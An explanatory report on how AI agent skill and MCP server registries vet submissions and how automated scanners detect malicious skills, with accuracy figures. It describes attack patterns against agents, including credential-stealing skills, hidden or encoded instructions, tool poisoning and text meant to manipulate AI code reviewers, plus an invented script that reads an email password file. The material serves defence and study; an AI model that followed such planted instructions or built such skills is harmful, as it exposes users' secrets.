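When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as "Community". If the system flags a connector as highly useful to Claude users, Anthropic may pass it to reviewers, who try out each of its tools. A connector that meets their requirements becomes "Verified" and gets a tick. Anthropic says this review is a test of quality and compatibility, not a security audit.

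An older version of the page, Anthropic's *Connector verification*, described Verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security". The new wording is more limited and more accurate, but people who learned what the tick meant from the old page may still trust the tick too much. Even a thorough test would have covered only the tools as they were that day, and a connector's developer can change them at any time.

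Anthropic's plugin directory is stricter. It scans each new version for security problems and compliance, and some findings put a version on hold until a reviewer has read it. By default, a reviewer must also publish every version, though Anthropic can let later versions of a plugin go live automatically once they pass. If an update fails the security scan, later updates must also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Otherwise, an attacker could keep submitting slightly different updates until one got past the scanner. During the hold, users keep getting the last published version.

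The policy for both Anthropic directories addresses some problems specific to agents. It bans hidden or encoded instructions and requires descriptions to match what a tool does. It also forbids skills and servers from directing Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, which would put part of their behaviour beyond review. The policy refers to initial and ongoing reviews, but the directory's terms do not oblige Anthropic to monitor what it lists.

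OpenAI scans every skill in a plugin, which can take up to two hours, and separately scans the tools of any MCP server. Developers of server-based plugins also have to supply five test cases in which the plugin should work and three negative ones, and to justify the hints they give about each tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. After approval, a changed skill needs a new ZIP file, but OpenAI picks up changes to a server automatically, and eligible changes go live after automated checks alone.

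| Registry | Who may publish under a name | What it stores | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Whoever controls the GitHub account or domain | Metadata | Names and formats |
| ClawHub | Whoever has access to the ClawHub owner account | Files for each version | Every release, by automated audit |
| skills.sh | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | An index of skills on GitHub | New or changed skills, after installation |
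| Docker MCP Catalog | Authors whose proposals Docker approves | Signed images of local servers | Local servers and their updates, by AI and staff |
| Anthropic connectors | Eligible paying customers; no domain proof | Listings of servers | Policy compliance; tool tests for Verified |
| Anthropic plugins | Anyone who can write to the repository | Particular commits | Every version, usually with a reviewer |
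| OpenAI plugins | People and businesses with a verified identity | ZIP packages and server addresses | Skills, server tools and test cases |

### What registries remove

Deleting a listing stops new users from finding it, but copies may remain elsewhere. On skills.sh, a skill flagged as malicious disappears from the rankings and search results, but anyone with a direct link can still install it after seeing a warning. Vercel says in *About skills.sh* that it excludes a skill from the directory entirely if it fails every partner audit. This threshold is lenient, since a skill that two of three security firms reject would not be excluded. Vercel also doesn't control the skill author's GitHub repository.

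ClawHub's staff have more options because they control the files. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, they can hide a listing, hold a publisher's future releases or ban the account, which also disables its access tokens. Users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions and impersonation to ClawHub, but it asks them to report vulnerabilities in a skill's own code to the author. So a skill with a dangerous but unintentional flaw can stay available if its author doesn't respond, as can a server listed in the official MCP Registry.

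When an owner deletes a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw reserves its name for 30 days. If the name then becomes free, a stranger could claim it while old tutorials still recommend it.

Wrongly rejecting a submission harms honest authors, and both ClawHub and Anthropic allow appeals. A plugin author can appeal each of Anthropic's decisions once. If Anthropic agrees that it wrongly refused a version, it publishes that version.

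### How ClawHub's growth outran its reviewers

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured how much scrutiny ClawHub's skills had received. They compared the registry in March and June 2026, partly reconstructing the March snapshot from archived records. The registry grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 over those 91 days. Developers had created 63% of the June listings in March and April.

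Basic records kept pace with this growth. The registry named an owner for 99.82% of the June listings and had at least one automated review status for 99.51%. Signs of human attention were much rarer, as 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment and only 1.72% had a comment. A star isn't a security review, so even the remaining 22% may not have had one, though some users surely read a skill without starring it or commenting.

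Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills. Signs of running commands appeared in 58% and network access in 57%, but destructive actions in only 1.6%.

The 85% figure shows how many skills a careful reviewer would need to look at, but it is a poor guide to how many are dangerous. Nearly all the matches came from patterns in the text, and the researchers didn't run the skills. A web address counts as evidence of network access, even if it only links to documentation. The harmless `csv-summary` skill would probably count too, because it tells the agent to run a script.

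Xiong and Zhang found evidence of at least one privileged action in 42,160 listings with no star or comment, a mismatch they call a reviewability gap. But skills with comments had slightly more kinds of privileged action on average (2.92, against 2.32 for skills with no star or comment), so the skills without feedback don't seem to be the more powerful ones.

The growth is a net gain of about 350 listings a day. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 58 hours a day, which would require a team of about ten, counting weekends. A large company could easily staff that, though perhaps an open-source project could not. However, 41.32% of listings had more than one version, and each new version has to be reviewed again. Ten minutes is also very little time to review a skill with several scripts.

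The pace then slowed. Between 22 June and 14 July, about 4,500 new listings appeared and 1,600 disappeared, including any that their authors withdrew. The registry also became harder for outsiders to check during the study, because a public Git archive of ClawHub's skills became inaccessible and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

### When the registry is the weak point

A registry that offers more services also gives attackers more to target. Smithery lists MCP servers and hosts many of them. In October 2025, the security company GitGuardian disclosed a flaw in Smithery's build system for these servers. The flaw had let outsiders read files on the build machine, including a credential with far broader permissions than necessary. An attacker could have used that credential to take control of more than 3,000 hosted servers, however well their developers had secured them. Smithery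 fixed the flaw before GitGuardian published its findings.

Verified publishers and clean scans would not have helped in that case, because the attacker would have replaced good servers after the checks. A break-in would do less damage at a registry that only stores metadata. The attacker could still point entries at the wrong packages, but wouldn't gain control of running servers or the users' keys that pass through them.

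Reviewing code with AI creates a similar exposure, because the code can contain text meant to manipulate the reviewing agent, perhaps into approving a bad update or revealing a secret. Docker therefore designed its review process to treat the AI reviewers as untrustworthy. They run in containers with no direct internet access, a read-only copy of the code, and no keys to the AI services they use. A manipulated reviewer could still produce a wrong report, but it couldn't leak those keys or change the code.

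### The case for open registries and the case for curated ones

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry have practical reasons to be permissive. The registry is a community project with limited capacity for moderation, and it supplies data to marketplaces that serve different users. A bank and a hobbyist need different rules, and each can choose a marketplace that suits them. A strict central registry would impose one set of rules on everyone and let one group decide which servers could be listed.

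Strict checks also have less effect than they seem to, because users can bypass a directory. Anthropic's customers, for example, can connect Claude to an unlisted server by entering its address. If a directory rejects too many useful servers, people may go around it and lose the benefit of its checks. Docker's catalogue also covers only a small share of the available servers. It lists a little over 300, while Docker says there are tens of thousands overall.

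Docker argues for curation because users need evidence of what code is running, who built it and why anyone should trust it. The malware campaigns provide another reason, since a single operator was often behind most of the malicious skills that researchers found. Such attacks depend on publishing many skills with little effort. An identity check, a human reviewer or Anthropic's limit of ten submissions a day per organisation would make that much harder, even if none could stop a patient attacker with one well-made skill.

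The argument for openness also depends on somebody downstream doing the checking, which is its weakest part. The official registry leaves scanning to package registries and marketplaces. Vercel and OpenClaw do run scans, but they still tell users to read a skill before installing it. The last check therefore falls to users, who have the least time and often the least expertise. The sparse feedback on ClawHub gives little reason to think that users are checking skills for one another.

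As a compromise, a registry could stay open but concentrate human review on its most popular skills. The top 1% of ClawHub's skills, about 650 of them, received 21% of all downloads, and the top 10% received 47%. A small team could read the top 1% in a few weeks. But the least popular half still accounted for nearly 12 million downloads, and popularity is easy to fake. Vercel saw people trying to inflate their install counts within days of launching skills.sh.

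It makes more sense for a company to find candidates in an open registry than to install from it directly. Docker lets companies define their own catalogues containing only servers they have approved, and the Model Context Protocol project publishes an interface that private registries can use for the same purpose. Someone at the company still has to read what goes into these catalogues and registries.

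## How does automated scanning work?

A scanner analyzes a skill's files, and sometimes a recording of the skill in use, and returns a verdict. The simplest scanners compare fingerprints, while the most ambitious are designed to check whether a skill does only what is in its description.

An invented skill, `tidy-notes`, makes the differences easier to follow. Its description reads "Tidies headings and bullet points in Markdown notes." Its `SKILL.md` tells the agent to run a Python script on the user's note, and the script contains these lines:

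```python
note = Path(sys.argv[1])
settings = (Path.home() / ".mailer" / "settings.toml").read_text()
note.write_text(tidy(note.read_text()))
```

The middle line reads the settings file of an email program, which contains the user's mail password and is unrelated to notes. The script never uses the contents. The line could be left over from another project or preparation for a later version that steals the password.

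### Known-malware lookup

The quickest check computes a content hash and looks it up in a database of previously examined files. ClawHub hashes each uploaded bundle and queries VirusTotal, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. OpenClaw says that if VirusTotal already has an AI review of the same bundle, ClawHub gets that verdict at once. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the bundle for a new scan.

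A match is strong evidence of malware, because somebody has already classified those exact bytes as malicious. No match means only that the database has no record of those bytes, so a slightly altered copy of known malware would pass. `tidy-notes` is new, so the lookup finds nothing.

Some lookups don't cover the whole skill. The VirusTotal engine in Cisco's open-source *Skill Scanner* checks only binary files, so it would skip all of `tidy-notes`, which consists of text and Python source.

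### Pattern rules

A pattern scanner searches a skill's files for text or byte sequences associated with attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Many scanners use rules written in YARA, a language for describing such sequences. A match shows only that the pattern is present, which may be for a legitimate reason.

AI-Infra-Guard, the scanner that Yang and colleagues built at Tencent, searches for reads of SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. It would probably pass `tidy-notes`, because the settings file of an obscure email program is unlikely to be on its list. It would flag the skill if the script read a `.env` file instead, but it would also flag a configuration manager that legitimately needs to read one. Yang and colleagues therefore use pattern hits only as clues about where to look more closely. OpenClaw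 likewise doesn't block a skill on pattern hits alone.

A scan with no hits is also weaker evidence of safety if the scanner couldn't read everything. Cisco's *Features* describes an analyzability score, the percentage of a skill's content, weighted by file size, that the scanner could inspect. By default, Cisco rates a score below 70% as high risk in itself.

### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, checks whether a program sends out sensitive data that it reads. Honest software commonly reads password files and contacts websites, but sending a password file's contents to a website is much harder to justify. The scanner parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its operations. It then marks sensitive *sources*, such as password files, and follows the data through variables, function calls and encodings. If the data reaches a *sink*, such as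 a network request, the scanner reports the whole chain.

Such analysis depends on the programming language. Cisco's data-flow engine covers only Python, and a separate engine handles chains of shell commands.

`tidy-notes` stores the settings in a variable and does nothing else with them. The analysis finds a source but no sink, so it correctly reports no chain. The method is built to detect theft, so it doesn't flag an unexplained read that leaks nothing.

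### Language-model review

A language model can read a skill's instructions as well as its code, and can take the skill's purpose into account. Yang and colleagues' system first indexes the files and collects pattern hits. The model then explores the skill with a limited set of tools, choosing which files to read and decoding hidden text, but never runs the skill. It compares the skill's behaviour with its declared purpose and classes the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" covers risky behaviour whose intent the model can't establish.

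The rules for a language-model reviewer are written in ordinary language. AI-Infra-Guard's rules for auditing MCP servers define each flaw, describe its signs, and specify when the model should not report it. Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to these exclusions because over-reporting is the most common failure of models used this way. Cisco offers two other ways to reduce over-reporting. One is to run the model several times and keep only the findings that appear in a majority of runs, and the other is to have a model check all the findings again for false alarms.

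This is the first method likely to flag `tidy-notes`. Yang and colleagues give almost the same example, noting that reading a `.env` file may be legitimate for a configuration tool but suspicious in an unrelated utility. OpenClaw also checks whether a skill's behavior fits its purpose in ClawScan, ClawHub's own audit system. A model that opens the script and makes this check should find no reason for a note formatter to read email settings. The right verdict would be "suspicious", because the files don't show why the line is there.

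Text in the files could manipulate the model, as it could with Docker's AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues tell the model to treat everything in the files as untrusted data. Their software also confines it to the skill's folder, so even if manipulated, it can't open the scanning machine's other files.

### MalSkills: following data across files

*MalSkills*, the scanner used in the seven-registry survey, applies both data-flow analysis and model review across a skill's files. The paper gives the example of a supposed troubleshooting skill whose `SKILL.md` asks the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks plausible alone, and the theft is apparent only from reading all three together.

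The scanner first extracts *security-sensitive operations*, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a server, using 2,665 rules that cover ten programming languages. A language model then looks for operations that the rules missed, such as a command that the instructions describe in prose. The model is prompted to give evidence with line numbers and not to give a verdict. When it repeatedly finds a pattern that no rule covers, the system drafts a new rule and tests it on separate skills before adding it.

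MalSkills next works out what each operation acts on. Program analysis, which currently covers Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, traces variables back to a particular file, address or command. The model fills gaps, for example by inferring that a variable called `token` and an "API key" in the instructions are the same secret. The scanner combines the results into a graph of files, operations, objects and data. For the troubleshooting skill, the graph contains a path from the credentials through the bundle to the upload.

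Finally, MalSkills compares the graph with patterns of known malicious behaviour. A pattern matches only if the operations are connected, so a skill that reads a password for one purpose and contacts a website for another shouldn't match. The model then reviews a summary of the relevant part of the graph and can also flag a workflow that no pattern covers.

The developers removed the scanner's components one at a time and retested it on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. Removing the extraction rules cut the number of malicious skills it caught from 92 to 27, while removing the model's final judgement raised the number of benign skills it wrongly flagged from 5 to 49. Removing the model from the extraction stage reduced detections by only one, and removing the malicious-behaviour patterns changed nothing. On this test, rules were better at finding operations and the model was better at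 judging them. The developers expect the other two components to help with stealthier attacks and to reduce costs. That is plausible, but this test couldn't show it because the malicious skills were drawn from known attacks.

For `tidy-notes`, MalSkills would record that the script reads the email program's settings, not just that it reads a file. No theft pattern would match, because the script doesn't send the data anywhere. The model might still mark the read as suspicious, but there would be little evidence that the skill is malicious.

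### Running the skill in a sandbox

A scanner can run a skill in an isolated environment and record what it does, instead of predicting its behavior. This is harder for a skill than for an ordinary program, because a skill's instructions do nothing until an agent follows them. The sandbox therefore needs an agent, a task and usually some fake passwords or files that a malicious skill could try to steal.

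*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox that collects four kinds of evidence: actions the agent performed or the sandbox blocked, programs and system calls that ran, network activity, and file changes. (A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file.) An action can be evidence of malicious intent even if the sandbox blocked it. The designers keep the agent's reports separate from the system logs. If an agent says it refused to send a password, its statement is evidence about the instructions but doesn't prove that a password was sent.

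A test run that shows no harm doesn't prove the code is safe, because the harmful part may never have run. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore defines three outcomes for each suspicion raised by reading the files. "Confirmed" means that the logs contain the predicted harm. "Refuted" means that the suspicious code ran under full monitoring and the harm didn't occur. Everything else is "inconclusive", including runs in which the agent refused, time ran out or the code never executed. Fixed rules determine the outcome from the logs, without a model's judgment.

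The scanner also has to establish that the skill caused the behavior it recorded, because agents can do odd things unprompted. *SkillSentry* (2026) proposes running each task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without. It builds a decoy environment around the skill's advertised purpose, including private files and credentials that the skill has no reason to access. It reports only effects that are traceable to the skill, absent from the run without it, and outside the skill's declared authority.

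A single run of `tidy-notes` would expose the read, because the script opens the settings file every time. Even if the file didn't exist in the sandbox, the system-call log would show the attempt. But Python also opens many files at startup, so the scanner still has to distinguish the settings file from the others. SkillSentry's comparison would help if it counts a read as an effect even when nothing further happens.

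Many systems would never run `tidy-notes`. Running skills is slow, so scanners often reserve the sandbox for skills that already look suspicious. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a skill reaches the sandbox only if both a model and a separate marketplace scanner have flagged it. A skill counts as malicious only when the logs contain a specific harmful act. Positive verdicts are therefore strong evidence, but a skill that passes either of the earlier checks is never run.

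### Behavioral Integrity Verification: comparing claims with contents

A scanner can also look for mismatches directly, by comparing what a skill claims to do with what its contents would do. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) treats each side as a set of capabilities and compares the two sets. It defines 29 capabilities in seven families: network, filesystem, running processes, environment, encoding, credentials and threats in the instructions themselves.

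The method first sorts a skill's contents into metadata, code and instructions according to what the text does, regardless of which file contains it. Wu and colleagues cite a real skill from earlier research that was presented as a messaging integration, but its metadata file contained an order for the agent to use the skill for every question a user asked. The method classifies such an order as an instruction, so the skill's author can't disguise it as a description.

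The scanner then builds the set of declared capabilities, D, from the metadata. A parser reads the structured fields and a language model reads the descriptions. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a plain-language account of the method, describes three filters that limit hallucinated capabilities. They reject answers that just repeat the list of capabilities, claims without a supporting quotation from the skill, and claims of high-risk capabilities when the surrounding text lacks relevant keywords.

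A parallel process builds the set of actual capabilities, A, from the code and instructions. A model reads the instructions. For Python, the scanner runs a full data-flow analysis that follows values between functions. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it uses simpler pattern matching within each file, so it can miss a chain that starts in one file and ends in another, the kind MalSkills was designed to catch.

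The comparison gives two kinds of mismatch:

- A − D: capabilities that the skill has but doesn't declare, which Wu and colleagues call *under-specification*.
- D − A: capabilities that it declares but never uses, or *over-specification*.

Under-specification is more dangerous because users can't consent to hidden behavior. The scanner also records data-flow chains and flags four combinations of capabilities, such as downloading a file and then executing it.

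Wu and colleagues treat mismatches as a measurement, not as proof that a skill is malicious. They found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 ClawHub skills. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight or unclear intent and the rest to malice, so most mismatches call for better documentation. The same classifier predicted that 8.8% of the skills were malicious, far more than the few per thousand that reviewers have confirmed in broader collections. Wu and colleagues describe these skills as candidates for review, and nobody ran them to check whether they were malicious.

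A language model reads the evidence and the original skill, then labels the skill safe or malicious. The system overrides a "safe" label if fixed rules rate the evidence as high or critical risk. In one real case, a skill hid code that would have given an outsider remote control of the computer. The model labelled the skill safe, but the override caught it.

The set comparison could miss `tidy-notes`. The skill declares that it reads and edits notes, so D contains reading and writing files. If the analyser records the extra line as reading a file, A contains the same two capabilities and the sets match. They differ only if the analyser recognises that the settings file stores credentials. Otherwise, detection depends on the model that reads the original skill at the end. Comparing *types* of access is consistent and easy to audit, but it ignores which file the skill reads, and that is what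 makes this skill odd. The method also doesn't record where network traffic goes, so a call to the skill's own service looks the same as a call to an attacker's server.

### What SkillFortify proves

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a scanner with a mathematical guarantee. It divides what a skill can reach into eight resources, including the filesystem, network, shell and clipboard. For each resource, a skill has one of four access levels, from lowest to highest: NONE, READ, WRITE and ADMIN.

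SkillFortify infers the access a skill needs from its contents. A web address implies at least READ on the network, for example, and a shell command implies WRITE on the shell. It then checks that the inferred level doesn't exceed the declared level for any resource. If every resource passes, the theorem states that the skill will never exceed its declared access in any run. The proof combines two inequalities for each resource:

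actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

The scanner verifies the right-hand inequality for each skill. The left-hand one relies on the assumption that the inference rules never underestimate what a skill does, which holds only for behaviour the rules cover. For example, if a script assembles a web address while it runs, the rules may find no address in its text. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and limits the guarantee to behaviour the analysis models. The theorem also requires a declaration to compare against, which the Agent Skills format doesn't require authors to supply.

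SkillFortify doesn't enforce the limits while a skill runs. A second theorem describes the enforcement a sandbox would guarantee if someone built one that checked every action and that no skill could escape.

Suppose `tidy-notes` declares WRITE access to the filesystem, which it needs to edit notes. WRITE includes READ, and the filesystem counts as one resource, so reading the email settings is within the declared limit. SkillFortify would correctly certify that the skill stays within its declared access, even though the skill would read the password. Bhardwaj says the theorem concerns confinement and isn't a test for malware.

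SkillFortify also looks for malware using pattern rules and a data-flow check, which looks for data that a skill encodes and sends out. In Bhardwaj's test on 270 generated malicious skills, the data-flow check fired 44 times, but only on skills the pattern rules had already caught. He reports this as a negative result and notes that his test skills may have been too simple to show a benefit.

### How the methods combine

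The results for `tidy-notes` change if a later version of the script also sends the settings to an outside address:

| Method | Script only reads the file | Script also sends it out |
|---|---|---|
| Known-malware lookup | No match | No match |
| Pattern rules | Hit only if a rule lists the file | Possible hit on the upload |
| Data-flow analysis | No chain | Chain from file to network |
| Language-model review | Suspicious, if the model opens the script | Suspicious or malicious |
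| MalSkills | Isolated read | Path that fits a theft pattern |
| Sandbox | Read in the logs | Read and connection in the logs |
| Behavioral Integrity Verification | Mismatch only if it recognises credentials | Undeclared network access |
| SkillFortify | Within declared access | Violation, if the address is visible and network access undeclared |

No single method is best at everything, so registries combine them. ClawScan, for example, uses pattern hits along with results from AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal and SkillSpector. OpenClaw uses the number of antivirus engines that flagged a skill only as background for this analysis. This is sensible because an engine that looks for known malware is little help in judging an unusual line in a new script.

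Readers can learn little from a scanner's name about which methods it used, because some methods run only if the user enables them. Only three of the ten engines in Cisco's tool run by default. They match patterns, check compiled Python files and analyse shell commands. Data-flow analysis of Python and language-model review are optional. According to pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for software written in Go, OpenClaw's tool for running several scanners side by side uses SkillSpector without a language model unless the user has configured access to one. A skill "scanned by Cisco" or "scanned by SkillSpector" may therefore have had no review that considered its purpose.

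A flag may also describe only what a skill can do, not whether its author is malicious. Snyk's *Skill Inspector*, a web page where anyone can submit a skill, rates direct access to bank accounts or trading platforms as a medium risk while noting that such access isn't inherently malicious.

### Scanning an MCP server

A skill is a folder that a scanner can read. For an MCP server, the scanner may have access to the code, a running server or both, and each allows different checks.

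If the server is running, a scanner can connect to it as a host would and request its tool definitions. Snyk's Agent Scan does this for the servers it finds in the settings of hosts such as Cursor and Claude Code. It checks the tool descriptions partly on the user's computer and partly by sending them to Snyk's online service. To connect to a local server, the scanner has to start it, which runs the code the user wanted to check. Agent Scan therefore shows the command and asks for approval first, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox.

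AI-Infra-Guard can also test a live server by calling its tools. The scanner picks out tools that look dangerous, sends them test inputs and examines the responses. Yang and colleagues count only the response as evidence, because the scanner itself wrote the hostile input. For example, the scanner should report a database tool that returns the contents of the database in response to a malicious query, but not one that rejects the query.

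Live scanning is well suited to detecting tool poisoning, because the harmful text is in the description, which the server has to send. It is much weaker at detecting hidden behavior in the tool's code. Suppose the author of `tidy-notes` offered the same function as a local MCP server. A live scan would find an honest-looking description and a tool that returns neatly formatted notes. It would miss the tool reading the email settings unless the scanner also monitored the server's file access.

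A scanner needs the source code or the package to find that line by inspection. AI-Infra-Guard's source audit has a model explore the project, look for flaws and review its findings to remove false alarms. The audit can trace data from a network request to a dangerous operation and compare a tool's description with its code. But Yang and colleagues tell the model to report only flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. This reduces noise, but it could lead the model to ignore a deliberate, purely local read like the one in `tidy-notes`.

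A scanner can usually download a local server's package from npm or PyPI and read it before anyone runs it. For a remote server, the scanner is normally limited to live scanning, and any source code the operator publishes may differ from what is running.

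## How accurate are the scanners?

A scanner's *sensitivity* is the share of bad skills it flags, its *specificity* is the share of good skills it leaves unflagged, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common bad skills are as well as on the scanner, so a scanner can do very well on a test set that is half malware and still be wrong about almost everything it flags in a real registry where few skills are bad.

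### An audit of ClawHub's three scanners

Xiong and Zhang, who measured ClawHub's growth, also tested the three scanners whose results ClawHub held in June 2026. One uses a language model, one does static analysis (reading files without running them), and the third is VirusTotal. All three had given a usable result for 61,990 listings. One or two of the scanners flagged 23,702 of these (38%), while all three flagged only 446. Of the 24,148 listings with any flag, 15,874 were flagged by the language-model scanner alone.

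Few of these flags marked a skill as malicious. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner is right. To judge that, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files behind each result. They compared the June listings with an archive of ClawHub's files from 20 March and kept only skills whose latest version matched the archive exactly. That left 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none. They sampled 180 of these, covering every combination of flags. Two reviewers labelled each skill independently, without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The reviewers decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag. The final rates weight each sampled skill by the number of skills it represents among the 276.

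The reviewers flagged a skill when it raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, and needed human review. That standard is much broader than "malicious", although access to something sensitive wasn't enough by itself.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
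| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The language-model scanner found the most skills that needed review but still missed nearly four in ten of them. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four in five. Its precision appears to be the highest of the three, but its interval overlaps with the language model's, so the audit doesn't establish which of the two is more precise. Among cases that no scanner flagged, a weighted 24.16% needed review.

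The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool needed review, so flags placed at random would have been right about 39% of the time. VirusTotal's flags were right 51% of the time, which is not much better, and the interval around that figure extends down to 39%. The test was a hard one for VirusTotal, which mainly looks for known malware, whereas the reviewers were looking for anything that needed review.

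All these rates apply only to the pool of 276 skills, which is less than 0.5% of the registry's listings. The pool contains only skills published by 20 March and not updated by June, so it excludes the thousands that arrived in April and any that their authors were actively maintaining.

### What such rates would mean across a registry

Suppose, for illustration, that a registry has 65,000 listings and that 0.16% of them (104) are malicious, the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on two other sites. Suppose also that the language-model scanner detects malicious skills as well as it detected skills in need of review, with 61.06% sensitivity and 81.28% specificity.

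| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | about 64 | about 40 | 104 |
| Not malicious | about 12,150 | about 52,750 | 64,896 |

Only about one in 190 flags (0.5%) would be right. Reading all the flagged skills, at ten minutes each, would take one person about a year (2,000 hours) and turn up 64 malicious ones. The scanner wrongly flags nearly one in five good skills. For half its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, that rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000.

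The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate of malware. If 0.5% of listings were malicious, about the highest estimate from outside ClawHub, fewer than 2% of flags would be right. The 0.16% figure may also be too high. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 157 skills behind that figure and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged the rest to be benign, risky but well-meant, or impossible to classify. On their count, the rate is about 0.1% and only 0.3% of flags would be right.

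The borrowed rates are the illustration's weak point, because real malware may be easier to recognise than a skill that merely needs review. Many of the 12,150 "wrong" flags would also be useful for identifying careless or over-privileged skills.

Scanners flag many skills in real registries. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected about 84,500 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub and found that 45.8% recommended against installing the skill. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. They then scored 2,887 flagged skills on how established the surrounding GitHub project was and whether its code and documentation explained what the skill did. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The true number may be higher, because an attacker can build a convincing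 project or take over a good one, and Holzbauer and colleagues use the score to sort cases rather than to make a final judgment.

*MalSkills* had 92% sensitivity and 95% precision on a balanced test set of 200 real skills, but its precision fell to 65% in a survey of 150,000 skills across seven registries. It still did much better than the scanner in the illustration, raising 220 false alarms in the survey. It would have raised about 7,500 if it had wrongly flagged 5% of the skills, as it did with the benign skills in the test set. One likely reason for the lower rate is that the benign test skills were popular ones from ClawHub, which probably do more than an average skill and so look more dangerous. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the survey missed.

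### Results on test sets

Most published accuracy figures come from test sets that researchers built, often with malicious skills they made themselves. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a static scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious samples covering 16 types of attack. They made 199 of the malicious samples by inserting harmful content into real skills. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious samples. Its flags were correct 63% of the time in a single run and 89% of the time under cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data.

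The scanner's sensitivity varied greatly by type of attack. It caught 93% of samples that sent data out, 42% of prompt injections, and none of the 11 samples that destroyed files. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or important work. Some attack types had very few samples (one had two), so only the large differences are meaningful.

*MalSkillBench* is far larger, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, and its developers kept only those whose attack they could confirm by running the skill in a sandbox. The benign skills are the most downloaded on ClawHub. The results for some of the scanners are:

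| Scanner | Sensitivity | Good skills wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

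Scanners that use a language model catch most of the malicious skills but wrongly flag many benign ones. The more conservative tools catch fewer malicious skills and wrongly flag fewer benign ones. VirusTotal's near-perfect precision is partly circular, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

Attacks written purely as instructions were the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99% of attacks carried by code but 75% of those carried by text, and only 36% of those that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers.

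Yang, Ying and colleagues ran six scanners on seven datasets in November 2026 and got the best overall results so far. The best scanner was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones, but no registry uses it. Cisco's scanner, the best of those that registries use, missed 4.9% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the scanners' accuracy, because the team left out every real skill it had classed as risky or suspicious, and those are the hardest for a scanner or a person to judge.

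### Why the same scanner gets different scores

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, merged malicious and benign skills from 13 public collections and tested scanners on three collections they had set aside. With that study included, at least five teams have tested Cisco's scanner:

| Test | Cisco's settings | Sensitivity | Good skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No language model; serious findings only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
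| *MalSkillBench* | No language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *MalSkillBench* | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default; any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Small local model | 85% | 67% |
| *MalSkills* | GPT-5.3-Codex | 96% | 23% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |

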